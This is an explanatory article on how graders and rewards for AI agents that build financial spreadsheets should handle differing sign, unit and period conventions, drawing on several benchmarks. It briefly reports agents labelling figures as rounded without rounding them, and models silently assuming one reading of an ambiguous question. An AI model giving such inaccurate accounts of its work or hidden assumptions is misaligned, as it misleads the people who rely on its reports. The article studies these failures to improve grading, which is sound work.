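# Sign, scale and period conventions in reward functions for financial spreadsheet tasks: prescribe one, accept several, or normalize

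## Why can two correct financial workbooks contain different numbers?

A financial workbook is a spreadsheet file that calculates figures such as revenue, profit, cash flow or loan payments, usually year by year or month by month, to help people decide whether to lend, invest or cut costs. AI agents, which are language models that can create and edit files on their own, now build these workbooks from written instructions. Training an agent to do this work, or measuring how well it does, requires a program that scores the finished workbook. In training, this score is called the reward, and the training process adjusts the agent to increase it.

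Most such programs compare numbers, and differing conventions make that harder. A convention is a choice about how to express a figure, and it is legitimate as long as the modeller applies it consistently. A modeller can enter a cost of $9 million as 9 or −9, and can use dollars, thousands or millions. An interest rate can be monthly or annual. Two modellers who choose differently can both be right and share hardly any numbers, while a third can make a mistake and get the same number that one of the others reached by choice.

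### How a grader scores a workbook

Take a small company. Its revenue falls from $12.0 million in the first year to $11.0 million in the second, while its costs rise from $9.0 million to $11.9 million. An operating profit of $3.0 million turns into a loss of $0.9 million, and revenue growth is −8.33% (a fall of 1.0 on 12.0). Separately, someone borrows $2,000,000 and repays it in 60 equal monthly instalments at a nominal annual rate of 12%, which is 1% a month. With each payment at the end of the month, the instalment is

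2,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1.01⁻⁶⁰) = $44,488.90.

The agent receives these inputs in the task prompt and must build a model, with certain results in agreed places called answer cells. The task's author has already solved the task, and the author's values for those cells are the reference answers. The grader, which may be an ordinary program or a language model, compares each answer cell with its reference answer and counts a match if the two differ by no more than a set amount, the tolerance. It then converts the matches into a reward, such as 1 if every cell matches and 0 otherwise, or the share of cells that match.

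*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes MBABench-2.0, a benchmark whose accuracy check follows this pattern. Each of its 101 tasks pairs an input workbook, which contains instructions, assumptions and questions, with a completed "golden solution". A program compares the agent's answers on the questions tab with the correct ones. An answer passes if it rounds to the correct value at the required precision or lies within one part in a million of it, which is about four cents for the loan instalment. A single wrong or missing answer fails the accuracy check for the whole task, and one task has 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues use the scores to compare agents, not to train them. Most published evidence on this kind of grading comes from benchmarks, so the effect of using the same rules as a training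 reward is a separate question.

Tolerances are meant to absorb rounding, not differences in sign or scale conventions. If the reference for the second year's profit is −0.9 and the cell holds 0.9, the gap is 200% of the reference. If the cell holds −900 because the workbook is in thousands rather than millions, the gap is 999 times the reference. A tolerance wide enough to cover either would accept almost any answer. The grader therefore needs a separate rule for sign and scale, because without one it marks every such difference as an error.

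The grader can then make two kinds of error: a false accept, which rewards a wrong answer, and a false reject, which fails to reward a correct one. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of the benchmark above, gives an example of a wrong calculation that a comparison of values would miss. An agent had to compute earnings over the last twelve months by adding up four quarters, but its window was off by one quarter. The quarters happened to be close in size, so the answer agreed with the expected value. The mistake was caught by a language model that read the workbook's contents as well as its answers.

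(A warning about vocabulary. Poeltl and colleagues use "false positive" for what is here a false reject, because their language-model judge looks for violations and a "positive" is a violation found. When experts checked 1,152 of that judge's verdicts on quality criteria, it had wrongly flagged 1.82% of the satisfied criteria and missed 11.1% of the violations. Those rates describe the judge, not the numerical comparison.)

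### Signs

A sign convention is the rule for which items, usually costs, a modeller enters as negative numbers. If costs are negative, profit is revenue plus costs, so 11.0 + (−11.9) = −0.9. If costs are positive, profit is revenue minus costs, so 11.0 − 11.9 = −0.9. Both workbooks show the same profit, but their cost cells have opposite signs.

The same choice arises in accounting and planning software. Jedox's *Sign Standard (Cash Flow)*, a help page for planning software, describes two ways to store the same accounts. In the first, all figures are generally positive, and weights of +1 or −1 produce the right totals. In the second, each figure's sign depends on its account type, and every weight is +1. Jedox notes that with positive storage, any routine that reads the figures needs the account type of each one, so a grader needs it too.

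Financial workbooks use more than two sign conventions. ACT Wiki's *Sign convention*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, lists assets against liabilities, income against expense, inflow against outflow, "mostly positive", and B/(W) (better or worse). The last can reverse a sign that seems obvious. If a company's costs rise by $2.9 million, a row for the change in costs holds 2.9, but a better-or-worse column holds −2.9 because higher costs are worse.

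Some signs come from the spreadsheet program. Excel's PMT function calculates loan instalments, and for the loan above the formula PMT(1%, 60, 2000000) returns −44,488.90. The $2,000,000 is positive because the borrower receives it, and the instalments are negative because the borrower pays them. OASIS, which maintains the OpenDocument file format, recorded the same rule for financial functions in its formula standard after a public comment revealed confusion between the conventions of different disciplines. A modeller who wants a positive instalment puts a minus sign in front of the function. Both practices are common, so an agent may deliver either sign without deliberately choosing it.

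### Scale, and what the screen shows

Scale is the unit in which a cell stores a figure. The second year's loss is −900,000 in dollars, −900 in thousands and −0.9 in millions. Percentages also vary in scale. A cell can store a fall of 8.33% as −0.0833 or, in a row whose label contains the percent sign, as −8.33.

Scale also causes some of the most common modelling errors. Hayes (2020), in *Intro to Financial Modelling part 10*, gives an energy-industry example in which a modeller multiplies output in megawatt hours by a price in pence per kilowatt hour to get revenue in pounds. The product must be multiplied by 1,000 to convert the energy units and divided by 100 to convert pence to pounds, so without these conversions the result is a tenth of the right answer. Hayes thinks every modeller has made errors by a factor of 100 or 1,000. This matters for grading because a missed conversion and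 a change of unit can both shift a number by a power of ten.

A spreadsheet cell has a stored value, which formulas use, and a number format, which controls only its appearance. A stored −900,000 can appear as −900,000, as (900,000) in the parentheses that accountants prefer, or as (0.9) under a format that hides the last six digits. When parentheses come from the format, the stored value is still negative, so they are not a sign convention. The percent format multiplies by 100 for display, so a stored −0.0833 appears as −8.33% and a stored −8.33 appears as −833%. Two workbooks can therefore look identical while their stored values differ by a factor of a million, and a grader that reads stored values can disagree with one that looks at a picture of the sheet.

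In MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues compare values regardless of how they are displayed, so parentheses, currency symbols, thousands separators and dashes for zero do not affect the comparison. They also accept a percentage given as a fraction and the reverse. Neither rule reconciles two workbooks whose stored amounts really differ.

### What the modelling standards settle

The *Financial Modelling Code* is a professional standard that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) published in 2018, drawing on seven existing methodologies and more than twenty modelling organisations. Its only firm requirement on signs is that the modeller make clear what a positive or a negative value means. ICAEW recommends a simple convention, applied throughout the model, with a label on each row and on any exception.

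ICAEW gives two examples of sign conventions and does not prefer either. A model can show what the company owns, earns or receives as positive numbers, and what it owes, spends or pays out as negative ones. Or it can follow a "normally positive" rule, under which every input, including costs, is entered as a positive number by default. The company's second-year costs are −11.9 under the first convention and 11.9 under the second. ICAEW advises against only the bookkeeper's convention, in which debits are positive and credits negative. Hayes, in a commentary on the code, explains that accrued revenue would then appear as a negative number in the profit and loss statement, which no board would understand.

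ICAEW treats scale similarly. It asks modellers to specify a base unit and label every value that departs from it, but does not say which unit to use. It also advises them to round only through the number format, so the instalment cell stores roughly 44,488.8954 and shows 44,488.90. A tolerance does handle this kind of difference.

The openness is deliberate. In *Improve your financial modelling practice* (2018), which announced the code, ICAEW's Excel Community describes paring existing methodologies down to what they had in common. On signs, that was evidently little more than the need for a clear rule. ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), a reissue with the same guidance on signs and units, opens by saying that no one way of building a model is right for every situation. Poeltl and colleagues also note that public codes leave the sign convention and the use of parentheses open, and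 that firms settle them in internal guidelines.

A more prescriptive standard makes grading harder. *The FAST Standard* (2019), from the FAST Standard Organisation, is a set of detailed design rules for spreadsheet models. It prescribes figures that are normally positive on Workings sheets, where the calculations are, and negative outflows on Presentation sheets, where the results are. A workbook that follows both rules contains the company's costs twice, once as 11.9 and once as −11.9, and both cells are right. A grader that searches the workbook for "costs" could find either sign, depending on which sheet it reads. The standard also calls for a unit beside every line item, but lets modellers omit it for the model's main currency unit if a note in the sheet's header gives that unit, for example thousands of dollars. The unit for a cell containing −900 may therefore be dozens of rows away.

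The two standards don't fully agree. ICAEW wants the same conventions throughout a model, "even in different parts", though it tolerates labelled exceptions, whereas FAST builds a change of sign into the model's structure. Hayes prefers proper signs in the outputs and whatever seems sensible in the inputs and calculations, so long as each category of item is consistent, which is closer to FAST than to the plain wording of the ICAEW code. All three agree on consistency and labelling. A reviewer can check whether the sign of a cost entry fits the row's label and the formulas that use the row, but can't look up whether 11.9 or −11.9 is correct.

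ICAEW's list of units also includes percentage rates, with the instruction to show whether they are annual or match the model's periods. This is period basis, the time assumption behind a figure. The loan's interest rate can be stated as 12% a year or 1% a month, and a payment can fall at the start or the end of the month. ICAEW's 2024 reissue lists the assumption that all cash flows occur at the end of the period as an example of what a model's guidance should state. Hayes reports that using an annual rate in a quarterly model without adjusting it is a very common mistake. Period basis needs a label, as scale does, but changing when a payment falls changes the amount paid, and no fixed factor such as 1,000 corrects every such difference.

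### Two correct workbooks and three errors

Suppose two agents receive the company's figures and the loan, with no instruction about signs or units. Both do the work properly.

| Item | Workbook A | Workbook B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the profit statement | $ million | $ thousand |
| Revenue, years 1 and 2 | 12.0 and 11.0 | 12,000 and 11,000 |
| Costs, years 1 and 2 | 9.0 and 11.9 | −9,000 and −11,900 |
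| Formula for operating profit | revenue − costs | revenue + costs |
| Operating profit, years 1 and 2 | 3.0 and −0.9 | 3,000 and −900 |
| Revenue growth, stored value | −0.0833 | −8.33 (label contains "%") |
| Monthly loan instalment, in dollars | 44,488.90 | −44,488.90 |

Every stored figure in one column differs from its counterpart in the other. If the task's author happened to build Workbook A and the grader only compares values, it will wrongly reject every answer in Workbook B.

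Three agents work in millions and enter costs as positive numbers, as in Workbook A, but all three get the second year's operating profit wrong. The reference value is −0.9.

The first answer computes costs minus revenue and enters 0.9, so the company appears to have made a profit in a year when it made a loss. The answer differs from the reference only in sign, as the cost rows of two correct workbooks might. In a row labelled "operating loss", 0.9 would be correct.

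The second adds costs to revenue and gets 22.9. Its formula is correct in Workbook B, but this workbook records costs as positive numbers. Mixed conventions often cause this kind of error (Hayes mentions tax calculations that add back items that are already negative). Changing the sign or scaling by a power of ten can't turn 22.9 into −0.9, so a grader can be lenient about conventions and still reject it.

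The third has the right formula but puts −900 in a row labelled "$ million", so it shows a $900 million loss for a company with $11 million in revenue. The number is a thousand times the reference, but the same −900 is correct in Workbook B because the label there is different.

Whether a reversed sign on a cost is harmless depends on how the rest of the workbook uses it. A cost is money going out, so a minus sign in front of it repeats what the label already conveys, whereas the sign of a profit is often the most important thing about it. Poeltl and colleagues base their rule on roughly this distinction. They accept either sign for costs and other outflows, require the correct sign for net figures, balances and differences, and never accept a different unit scale for amounts. Yet one of the real failures they report is an agent that booked a payroll-tax payment, which is an outflow, as an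 inflow. When a workbook counts such a payment as money received, its cash total is too high by twice the payment, even though the tax cell differs from the correct one only in sign.

A designer of reward functions can respond in three ways. The designer can prescribe one convention, either by stating it in the task or by building it into a template. The designer can also give the grader a variant list, which is a set of acceptable values for each item, each derived from a recognized convention. The third option is to normalize the answer and the reference before comparing them, for example by taking absolute values or trying several scale factors.

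## What does stating one convention in the task achieve, and what does it miss?

Workbooks A and B differ because nobody told their builders which convention to use, and the most direct remedy is to state one in the task. If the task specifies negative costs and amounts in millions, then 11.9 in a cost row departs from the instructions, and a grader that compares values can fairly reject it. The grader needs no new rule, but the task's author has to foresee every place where two conventions would give different numbers.

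### House standards in MBABench-2.0

MBABench-2.0 is a detailed example of this design. Poeltl and colleagues give every agent the input workbook and a short text file of "house standards", written in the style of a finance firm's internal guidelines. Its rule on signs is "Costs and outflows negative, revenues and inflows positive, everywhere". The file explicitly applies this rule to two awkward items, the add-backs in an EBITDA bridge (the calculation from profit to earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) and movements in working capital (the money a business has in stock and unpaid customer invoices, less what it owes its suppliers).

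Amounts are in millions of dollars unless the task specifies otherwise, and every block and column is headed with its unit and currency. Anything in another unit, such as a headcount or a price per share, needs its own label. Periods follow the company's fiscal year, or the calendar year if the task doesn't specify a fiscal year, and discounting over a partial period uses the actual number of days divided by 365.

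Agents see these conventions but never the 129 criteria used to grade their work. Poeltl and colleagues give two reasons for supplying the file. First, it guards against false rejects, since an agent should not lose marks for a convention it could not infer. Second, it simplifies the work of the language model that judges most of the criteria. With a known specification, the judge only has to check whether a workbook conforms. Without one, it would have to decide each time whether an unfamiliar alternative was acceptable, and its verdicts on different agents would be harder to compare.

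Finance experts wrote the tasks from scratch and reworded the instructions repeatedly to remove the ambiguities they found. Where finance has no uniform term or convention, they followed prevailing industry practice in both the instructions and the golden solution. They left out worked examples and explicit formulas because practitioners don't phrase requests that way. Humans reviewed the solutions, and a language model compared each one with its instructions. A task entered the benchmark only after at least two review runs had found no errors.

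This kind of review is good at catching a solution that contradicts the instructions, but a reviewer who already has the solution may not notice that the instructions also allow another answer.

Across the 14 main combinations of model and harness (the software through which a model works), Poeltl and colleagues found that workbooks keep one sign convention and one unit scale throughout and often document the convention. This shows that agents can work consistently under a prescribed convention, but not that the prescription caused the consistency. All 101 tasks came with the same house standards file, so there is no comparison with agents working without it. An agent that enters costs as negatives out of habit would produce the same result as one that read the rule.

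Some lines of the file had less effect. Grok 4.6 routinely merges cells, which the file forbids, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes omits the glossary that the file requires. Under the file's rounding rule, modellers should state their rounding beside the figures, with the suggested wording "$mm, rounded to $0.01mm". Several agents put labels like this on sheets where they had only limited the number of decimals displayed, without rounding any values. In one of GPT-5.6 Sol's workbooks, none of the roughly 9,900 formulas on the sheets with such labels used a rounding function. The agents had probably copied the wording without doing the rounding it describes. Unit labels can fail in the same way, since writing "$mm" above a column doesn't change the numbers below it.

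### How a template fixes the convention

A task author can also prescribe a convention without stating it, by supplying a workbook that already follows it. Suppose the agent receives Workbook B with the first year complete and the second year's costs missing. The header is "$ thousand", the first year's costs are −9,000, and the profit formula adds revenue and costs. The only correct entry is −11,900. If the agent enters 11,900, the workbook shows a profit of 22,900, and if it enters −11.9, the profit is 10,988.1. Either entry would be valid in a workbook with different conventions, but both produce a false profit here, so the grader can require the exact value.

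*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) introduces a benchmark with this advantage. It covers generation, debugging and visualization tasks built from real business data, including financial reports and corporate filings. Poeltl and colleagues describe each task as starting from a complete workbook with parts removed or errors injected, so most of the structure is still there. Outside the visualization tasks, the grader largely checks whether cell values match the reference. That check is strict about sign and scale, but the surrounding cells usually show the agent which to use.

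The agent still has to look at the neighbouring cells to find the convention they use. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the best of eight frontier models completes 34.89% of the tasks, and accuracy on debugging is as low as 12.00%. The failure analysis points mainly to agents inspecting the spreadsheet too little and choosing the wrong target cells. It doesn't count sign or scale errors separately, but an agent that barely inspects a sheet will miss a convention shown only in neighbouring cells. In debugging tasks, those cells may also contain the injected error. If someone has flipped the sign of the first year's costs, an agent that copies the pattern will spread the mistake to other cells.

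Templates also narrow what the task tests. An agent that fills a gap in Workbook B never has to choose a convention or keep to it across a dozen sheets. In MBABench-2.0, the agent builds the calculation sheets itself. The input workbook can contain several hundred assumption values, but they don't reliably show which signs to use, because an assumptions tab may well list a cost as positive when the house standards require it to be negative in the model. Without a completed calculation to imitate, the agent depends on the written rule.

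### What happens when nothing is stated

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied how language models handle financial questions that leave something out, using Indian mutual funds rather than spreadsheets. These funds come in two plans, Direct and Regular, with the same portfolio but different fees. Over the same three years, one fund returned 14.72% a year in its Direct plan and 13.97% in its Regular plan, so "What are the returns?" has at least two correct answers. They call it frame collapse when a model settles on one interpretation without establishing it or saying so. Because the resulting number is real, it passes a check against the source data.

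The first study tested three models under two conditions. In one, a lookup tool returned a single record with an ambiguous field name, and in the other, the model saw every candidate figure with a clear label. For 14 questions, each asked in three wordings, the figure in the single record was not the quantity the user wanted. On these questions, the three models together gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 with the ambiguous record and 7 out of 126 with the labelled data. One question asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, and the record had a field called "growth" with the value 84,955. GPT-4.1 reported this as the net inflow, but it was the change in assets, which was 2.9 times the true inflow. Four of five further models did at least as badly, with 99 to 113 wrong answers. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave 38 and mostly pointed out the gap or asked about it.

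When Yadav and colleagues rewrote the questions to name the field they needed, wrong answers fell only from 131 to 130 of 558. This result is weaker evidence against prescribing a sign convention than it appears. With the ambiguous record, the data often didn't contain the figure the user wanted, so a clearer question couldn't help. By contrast, an agent can always apply a sign convention to a value it already has.

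The second study is a closer parallel. Eleven models answered questions that either stated both which plan the investor held and whether the money went in at once or monthly, or left one of the two open. With both stated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got every item right, and most of the others got 75 to 99% right. With one left open, 149 of 713 usable answers gave a figure without mentioning the choice, and five of the models accounted for 140 of them. The defaults were systematic. Of these 149 answers, the 81 where the question left open how the money went in all assumed a single lump sum, although the investor had written "I have been investing". Answers that showed both plans put the one in the table's first column first in 130 of 145 cases.

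If agents treat signs and units the same way, they will fill in an unstated convention from the model's habits and the layout of the inputs, rather than produce an even mix of positive and negative costs. The task's author may not share that default. Yadav and colleagues stress that they show how such failures arise, not how common they are. Language models coded the answers, and people checked a sample. "Unit and scale" is one of the fourteen dimensions on which they say a question can be incomplete, but the studies focus on others, such as what a figure measures and which tax rule applies.

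Yadav and colleagues' results also give some support to the idea that a judge needs a specification. They had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers from the condition with the ambiguous record, 96 of them wrong. Given the data and a dictionary of what each field measures, but not the intended reading of the question, the judge passed 42 of the wrong answers. When it was also given the intended reading, it passed none, but it rejected 23 of 61 acceptable answers, up from 17. The judge's instructions also differed slightly between the two setups. A grader given the one intended interpretation catches more errors, but it also rejects more answers that are merely different.

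*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tests models on word problems designed to leave nothing out. It generates them from templates whose code computes the reference answer, and it checks each template for consistent units and complete inputs. It also sorts two models' errors on 200 of these problems, with a separate category for mistakes of sign or direction. GPT-5-mini solved most of the problems. Its errors were mainly in calculation and financial concepts, and other types were rare. Finance-Qwen, a weaker model trained for finance, made errors on most problems and of many kinds, though concepts and calculation again dominated. So when a question is short and complete, sign is a small part of what goes wrong for a strong model. This is little evidence about workbooks with hundreds of rows, where the agent has to apply a convention consistently throughout.

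A task can supply every input and still leave the direction of a subtraction open. In "By how much did the company's profit change?", profit went from 3.0 to −0.9, so the answer could be −3.9 or a fall of 3.9. FinChain allows a 5% deviation from the reference, and the two answers are 200% apart, so its formula would mark one of them wrong. Xie and colleagues mention a similar dataset, FinanceReasoning (2025), which includes solutions in executable Python. An author writing code has to pick a direction for the reference answer, but this helps the agent only if the author also states that direction in the question.

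### Does prescribing test finance or obedience?

If the task says to enter costs as negative numbers, an agent that enters a positive cost has failed to follow instructions, but it may still understand that costs reduce profit. A critic could therefore say that stating the convention makes the task test reading instead of finance.

The error analysis in MBABench-2.0 at first seems to support this. Of all the attempts that failed the accuracy check, Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% to misreading the instructions, 28% to a lack of professional judgment, 15% to blank answers and broken files, 11% to errors in building the model, and 2% to implausible results that the agent let pass. Misreading and poor judgment together account for 85% of failures among the twelve frontier agents and 52% among the eight weaker ones.

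None of these shares is specific to conventions. The misreadings include paying a full monthly salary twice a month and using simple interest where the task asked for the Canadian compound method. On one task, seven agents gave the balance of share capital and additional paid-in capital, 933.6 million, where the question asked for its cash-flow movement, 26.4 million. No rule about signs or units would have prevented any of these errors. The figures also don't show how many agents would have failed without the house standards. They do show that reading instructions is already a large part of the difficulty, so a designer who adds more instructions should expect some agents to miss some of them.

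A decent reply to the critic is that following the house rule is part of the job. A junior analyst who delivers positive costs to a firm that uses negative ones has made a mistake, whatever they know about finance, and a colleague who links to the sheet will get wrong totals. The objection has more force when someone reads the score as a measure of financial understanding, or when every task prescribes the same rule. In training, an agent that always sees "costs negative" can earn the reward by habit and never learn to read the instruction. Alternating between two conventions from task to task would make the agent read it, but this is a suggestion that MBABench-2.0 does not test.

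Judging by the examples in MBABench-2.0, prescribing a convention removes little of value from a task, although the other complaint against it is that a professional ought to make that decision. The failures of judgment there include repaying debt from cash while a committed credit line sat unused, and comparing a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that left it out. An agent has to make those decisions whether costs are shown as positive or negative.

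Professionals sometimes have a good reason to depart from the house rule, though, and the file allows for this. The task's own instructions take precedence, and "departures are fine with a reason noted on the cover". This is sensible advice to staff, but it makes grading harder. Suppose an agent builds its model in thousands to match the client's accounts and explains this on the cover, as the house standards allow. If it also reports its answers in thousands, and the question didn't name a unit, the accuracy check rejects them all because it never accepts a different scale for amounts. A designer who prescribes a convention should either drop the exception for noted departures or give the grader a way to read the note.

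### What one rule leaves open

A one-line sign rule works well for revenue and ordinary costs, but it is harder to apply to items that are not plainly money in or money out.

Suppose customers owe the company $1.0 million at the end of the first year and $1.4 million at the end of the second. Working capital has risen by $0.4 million, and because that cash hasn't arrived, the cash flow statement shows −$0.4 million. The house standards apply the inflow and outflow rule to movements in working capital, which determines the sign in the cash flow row. But they don't determine the sign when a question asks for "the change in working capital", which one reader would naturally give as $0.4 million and another as −$0.4 million. The accuracy check requires the right sign for differences, so one of those readers fails.

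Add-backs cause more trouble. Suppose $0.5 million of the second year's costs is depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. EBITDA is then −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. The rule makes costs negative "everywhere", including in add-backs. One modeller treats depreciation as a cost, enters −0.5 in the bridge and subtracts it. Another reasons that an add-back raises the result, so enters 0.5 and adds it. Both get −0.4 and can claim to have followed the file. A third enters −0.5 and adds it, which gives −1.4. The rule mentions add-backs clearly because they cause trouble, but its wording still permits two readings.

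The rule doesn't cover balances, such as the $2,000,000 that the borrower owes on the first day, because a balance is neither an inflow nor an outflow. One of the two conventions in the ICAEW code would make this debt −2,000,000 and the other 2,000,000. The house standards default to ordinary professional practice for anything they don't mention, and most modellers would probably enter the debt as a positive number. But an agent then has to infer the convention, which the file was supposed to make unnecessary.

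In one case, agents do lose marks over a convention that the file leaves out. The rubric of Poeltl and colleagues requires negative numbers in parentheses, and several agents lose credit for using minus signs. The house standards specify dashes for zeros and the number of decimals, but don't mention parentheses. The omission doesn't affect the accuracy check, but it shows how easily experts can leave a requirement out of a rulebook when they write it separately from the rubric.

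Reference answers can also break the rulebook. MBABench-2.0 provides its golden solutions as reference calculations and didn't grade them on the other criteria, which include a consistent sign convention. If a task only prescribes a convention and its reference answer breaks it, the grader would reject every agent that followed the rule. The task author should therefore run the reference workbook through the same convention checks as the agents' workbooks.

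### A clear statement and an ambiguous one

Here is a convention statement for the company and the loan that sounds professional and isn't good enough:

> Enter figures in millions, with costs and other outflows as negative numbers.

And here is a longer one that settles the same items:

> These rules apply to the values stored in cells, not to how they are displayed. Enter revenue, costs and profit in millions of US dollars, so that $2,500,000 is 2.5. Enter revenue as a positive number and each cost as a negative number. A loss is negative. For a change between years, subtract the earlier year's value from the later year's. Enter growth rates as fractions, so that a fall of 5% is −0.05. Enter the monthly loan instalment in US dollars, as a negative number.

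| Item | Under the longer statement | Under the short statement |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, year 2 | −11.9 | −11.9 |
| Operating profit, year 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Change in costs | −2.9 | −2.9 or 2.9 |
| Revenue growth | −0.0833 | −0.0833 or −8.33 |
| Monthly loan instalment | −44,488.90 | −44,488.90 or −0.0444889 |

The short statement leaves three items with two possible answers each, so eight sets of answers comply with it, and a strict grader with one set of reference answers would reject seven of them. The choice of scale also affects how large an error the grader accepts. If the author puts the instalment in millions and asks for two decimals, the reference becomes −0.04, and a grader that compares rounded values would pass any instalment between roughly $35,000 and $45,000.

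The longer statement has two drawbacks. Telling the agent which year to subtract from which gives away a small part of the calculation, and Poeltl and colleagues avoided explicit formulas to keep requests realistic. The statement also needs six rules for five items, and at that rate a model with 130 questions would have too many rules to be usable. It would be more practical to state a short general rule and write the exceptions next to the answer cells they concern.

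Experiments by Yadav and colleagues offer some indirect support for that placement. They gave an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they had picked because it failed in earlier runs, questions that depended on one fact about the investor. When a tool description only mentioned the fact, the agent looked it up in 1 run out of 10. When a tool input or checklist line required it, the agent looked it up in all 10. With a checklist, GPT-4.1 also looked up the fact in all 10 runs but still got every answer wrong, so requiring a lookup doesn't guarantee that the agent uses what it finds. Two newer models looked up the fact without prompting.

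An author can find the exceptions that need their own line by giving the draft task to two modellers who haven't seen the solution. If their answers differ only in sign or by a power of ten, and neither modeller has made a mistake, the task statement is missing a rule.

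## How can a grader accept several conventions without accepting errors?

If two careful modellers return 11.9 and −11.9 for the same costs, the grader can accept both numbers, and the task author doesn't have to add a rule. The agent can then choose its own convention, as a modeller can in a firm without house rules, but the author must work out in advance which other numbers would be correct in each answer cell. This is difficult because mistakes can produce some of the same numbers.

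### The variant list

Let gᵢ be the reference answer for item i and aᵢ the agent's answer. The variant list Vᵢ(gᵢ) contains gᵢ itself and the value that gᵢ would become under each other convention the author recognizes for that item. The grader accepts aᵢ if

|aᵢ − v| ≤ t(v) for at least one v in Vᵢ(gᵢ),

where t(v) is the tolerance. With only gᵢ on the list, this is the ordinary strict comparison. The tolerance depends on v because it has to change with the unit: 0.01 is one cent if the answer is in dollars, but $10,000 if it is in millions.

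Some reward functions already accept a list of this kind. Fireworks AI's *Math Evaluation*, a help page for a library of reward functions, uses the example of 1/4 + 1/6 and lists both "5/12" and "0.41666" as expected answers, with a tolerance of 0.001. These are practically the same number, so accepting both does no harm. But 11.9 and −11.9 are different numbers, and each is wrong in some financial workbooks, so whoever writes the list needs a reason for every value on it.

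### Why a cost gets two signs and a profit only one

A value belongs on the list of accepted values if a correct workbook might hold it in that cell and no likely mistake would produce it.

Accepting both signs is reasonable for costs. A cost row adds up amounts of the same sign, so there is no subtraction to get backwards, and a minus sign usually comes from the modeller's convention. Operating profit is one amount minus another, so an agent that subtracts in the wrong order gets the right size with the wrong sign. This is how the first of the three faulty workbooks turned a loss of 0.9 into a profit of 0.9. If the author lists both signs for profit, the grader will accept this common error to accommodate a convention that hardly anyone uses. The exception is a row labelled "operating loss", for which the author can specify the sign in the question.

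| Item | Reference | Other value a correct workbook could hold | Likely mistake with the same result | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs, year 2 | 11.9 | −11.9 | None in this cell alone | Yes |
| Operating profit, year 2 | −0.9 | 0.9, if the row is labelled "operating loss" | Subtracting revenue from costs | No |
| Change in costs | 2.9 | −2.9 | Subtracting the later year from the earlier | Depends on the cost rows |
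| Revenue growth | −0.0833 | −8.33 | Multiplying by 100 in a cell with a percent format | Yes, if the grader also checks the format |
| Monthly loan instalment | 44,488.90 | −44,488.90 | None in this cell alone | Yes |

A change in costs of −2.9 is correct in a workbook with negative costs, because −11.9 − (−9.0) = −2.9, but in a workbook with positive costs it appears only if the agent subtracted the years in the wrong order. A list of accepted values for that cell cannot separate the two cases, because they differ in the sign of the cost rows.

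An item's name can also mislead the author. Suppose the tax rate is 25% and the company can claim a refund of $0.225 million on its second-year loss. An agent that taxes the loss as if it were a profit records a payment of $0.225 million. If the author has classed tax as a cost and listed both signs, the grader accepts this error. Tax, net interest and movements in working capital can all change direction from one year to the next, so they need the same narrow list as a profit, even when they appear among the costs.

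### The rule in MBABench-2.0

Poeltl and colleagues don't write a separate list for each question. Their accuracy check has a rule for each class of item, which amounts to generating the list from the item's type:

| Class of item | Accepted values for a reference g |
|---|---|
| Costs and other outflows | g and −g |
| Net figures, balances, differences and all other items | g only |
| Percentages | The same percentage as a fraction or as a percentage number |
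| Amounts in another unit scale | None |

The check also treats "N/A" and other ways of stating that a value lies beyond the model's time horizon as equivalent. Every question has one definitive answer, so the rules only have to cover the different ways an agent might express it.

The house standards require negative costs, but the benchmark's experts did not hold its reference workbooks to that convention. Accepting either sign therefore protects agents that follow the standards. If a golden solution stores a cost as 11.9, an agent that answers −11.9 still passes.

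Suppose Workbook A is the reference and an agent submits Workbook B. The grader compares eight figures and accepts two, the growth rate of −8.33 and the instalment of −44,488.90. It rejects the other six because they are in thousands. If the agent had built Workbook B in millions and kept its signs, all eight would pass. The grader also rejects all three wrong profits, because 0.9 has the wrong sign for a net figure, 22.9 is a different number, and −900 is on a different scale.

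In this example, the rule produces no false accepts, and its false rejects all come from the unit of the amounts. That strictness is fair here because the house standards state the unit. If a task didn't state the unit, the grader would fail a sound workbook for using a different one.

As worded, the percentage rule can accept an error because the grader ignores how a cell displays its value. It accepts −8.33 in a cell with a percent format, which shows the reader a fall of 833%. The cell combines a number that is right under one convention with a format that is right under the other.

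### A payroll tax booked as an inflow

This rule would accept the payroll-tax payment that the agent booked as money received, because it allows either sign for an outflow. Poeltl and colleagues class the mistake as an implementation error, meaning that the instructions were clear but the agent still built the model wrongly.

They don't give the amounts, so suppose that in one month the company receives $2.0 million from customers and pays $1.0 million in salaries and $0.3 million in payroll tax. Its net cash flow is 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.3 = $0.7 million. The agent enters salaries as −1.0 but the tax as 0.3, so it gets 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.3 = $1.3 million.

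The agent's answers on the payroll tax and the salaries would pass, because 0.3, for example, differs from −0.3 only in sign. Its answer on the net cash flow would fail, because no convention makes 1.3 equal to 0.7. The either-sign rule is therefore safe only if the author also asks about a figure that depends on the sign and the reward gives that figure enough weight. In MBABench-2.0, one question on net cash would be enough, because a single wrong answer fails the accuracy check. If the reward were the share of matching cells, the same agent would get three of the four figures right and receive 75% of the reward, despite reporting a net cash flow almost double the true one.

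Poeltl and colleagues drew their questions at random from each model's main results and, where applicable, from its periods. A large sample will usually include some totals that a reversed payment affects, but a small one may not. If a fifth of a model's figures are totals that depend on the tax row, ten independently drawn questions have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing them all. A task author who accepts either sign for an outflow would do better to add a question about a net figure than to rely on chance.

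### The percentage list in mathematics graders

Some graders for mathematics have a built-in variant list for percentages. An answer to a mathematics problem often arrives as a bare number, so a model may write 25 where the reference is 0.25. The function math_equal, which several open-source projects share in slightly different versions, deals with this by replacing a numerical reference g with the list

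{g/100, g, 100g}

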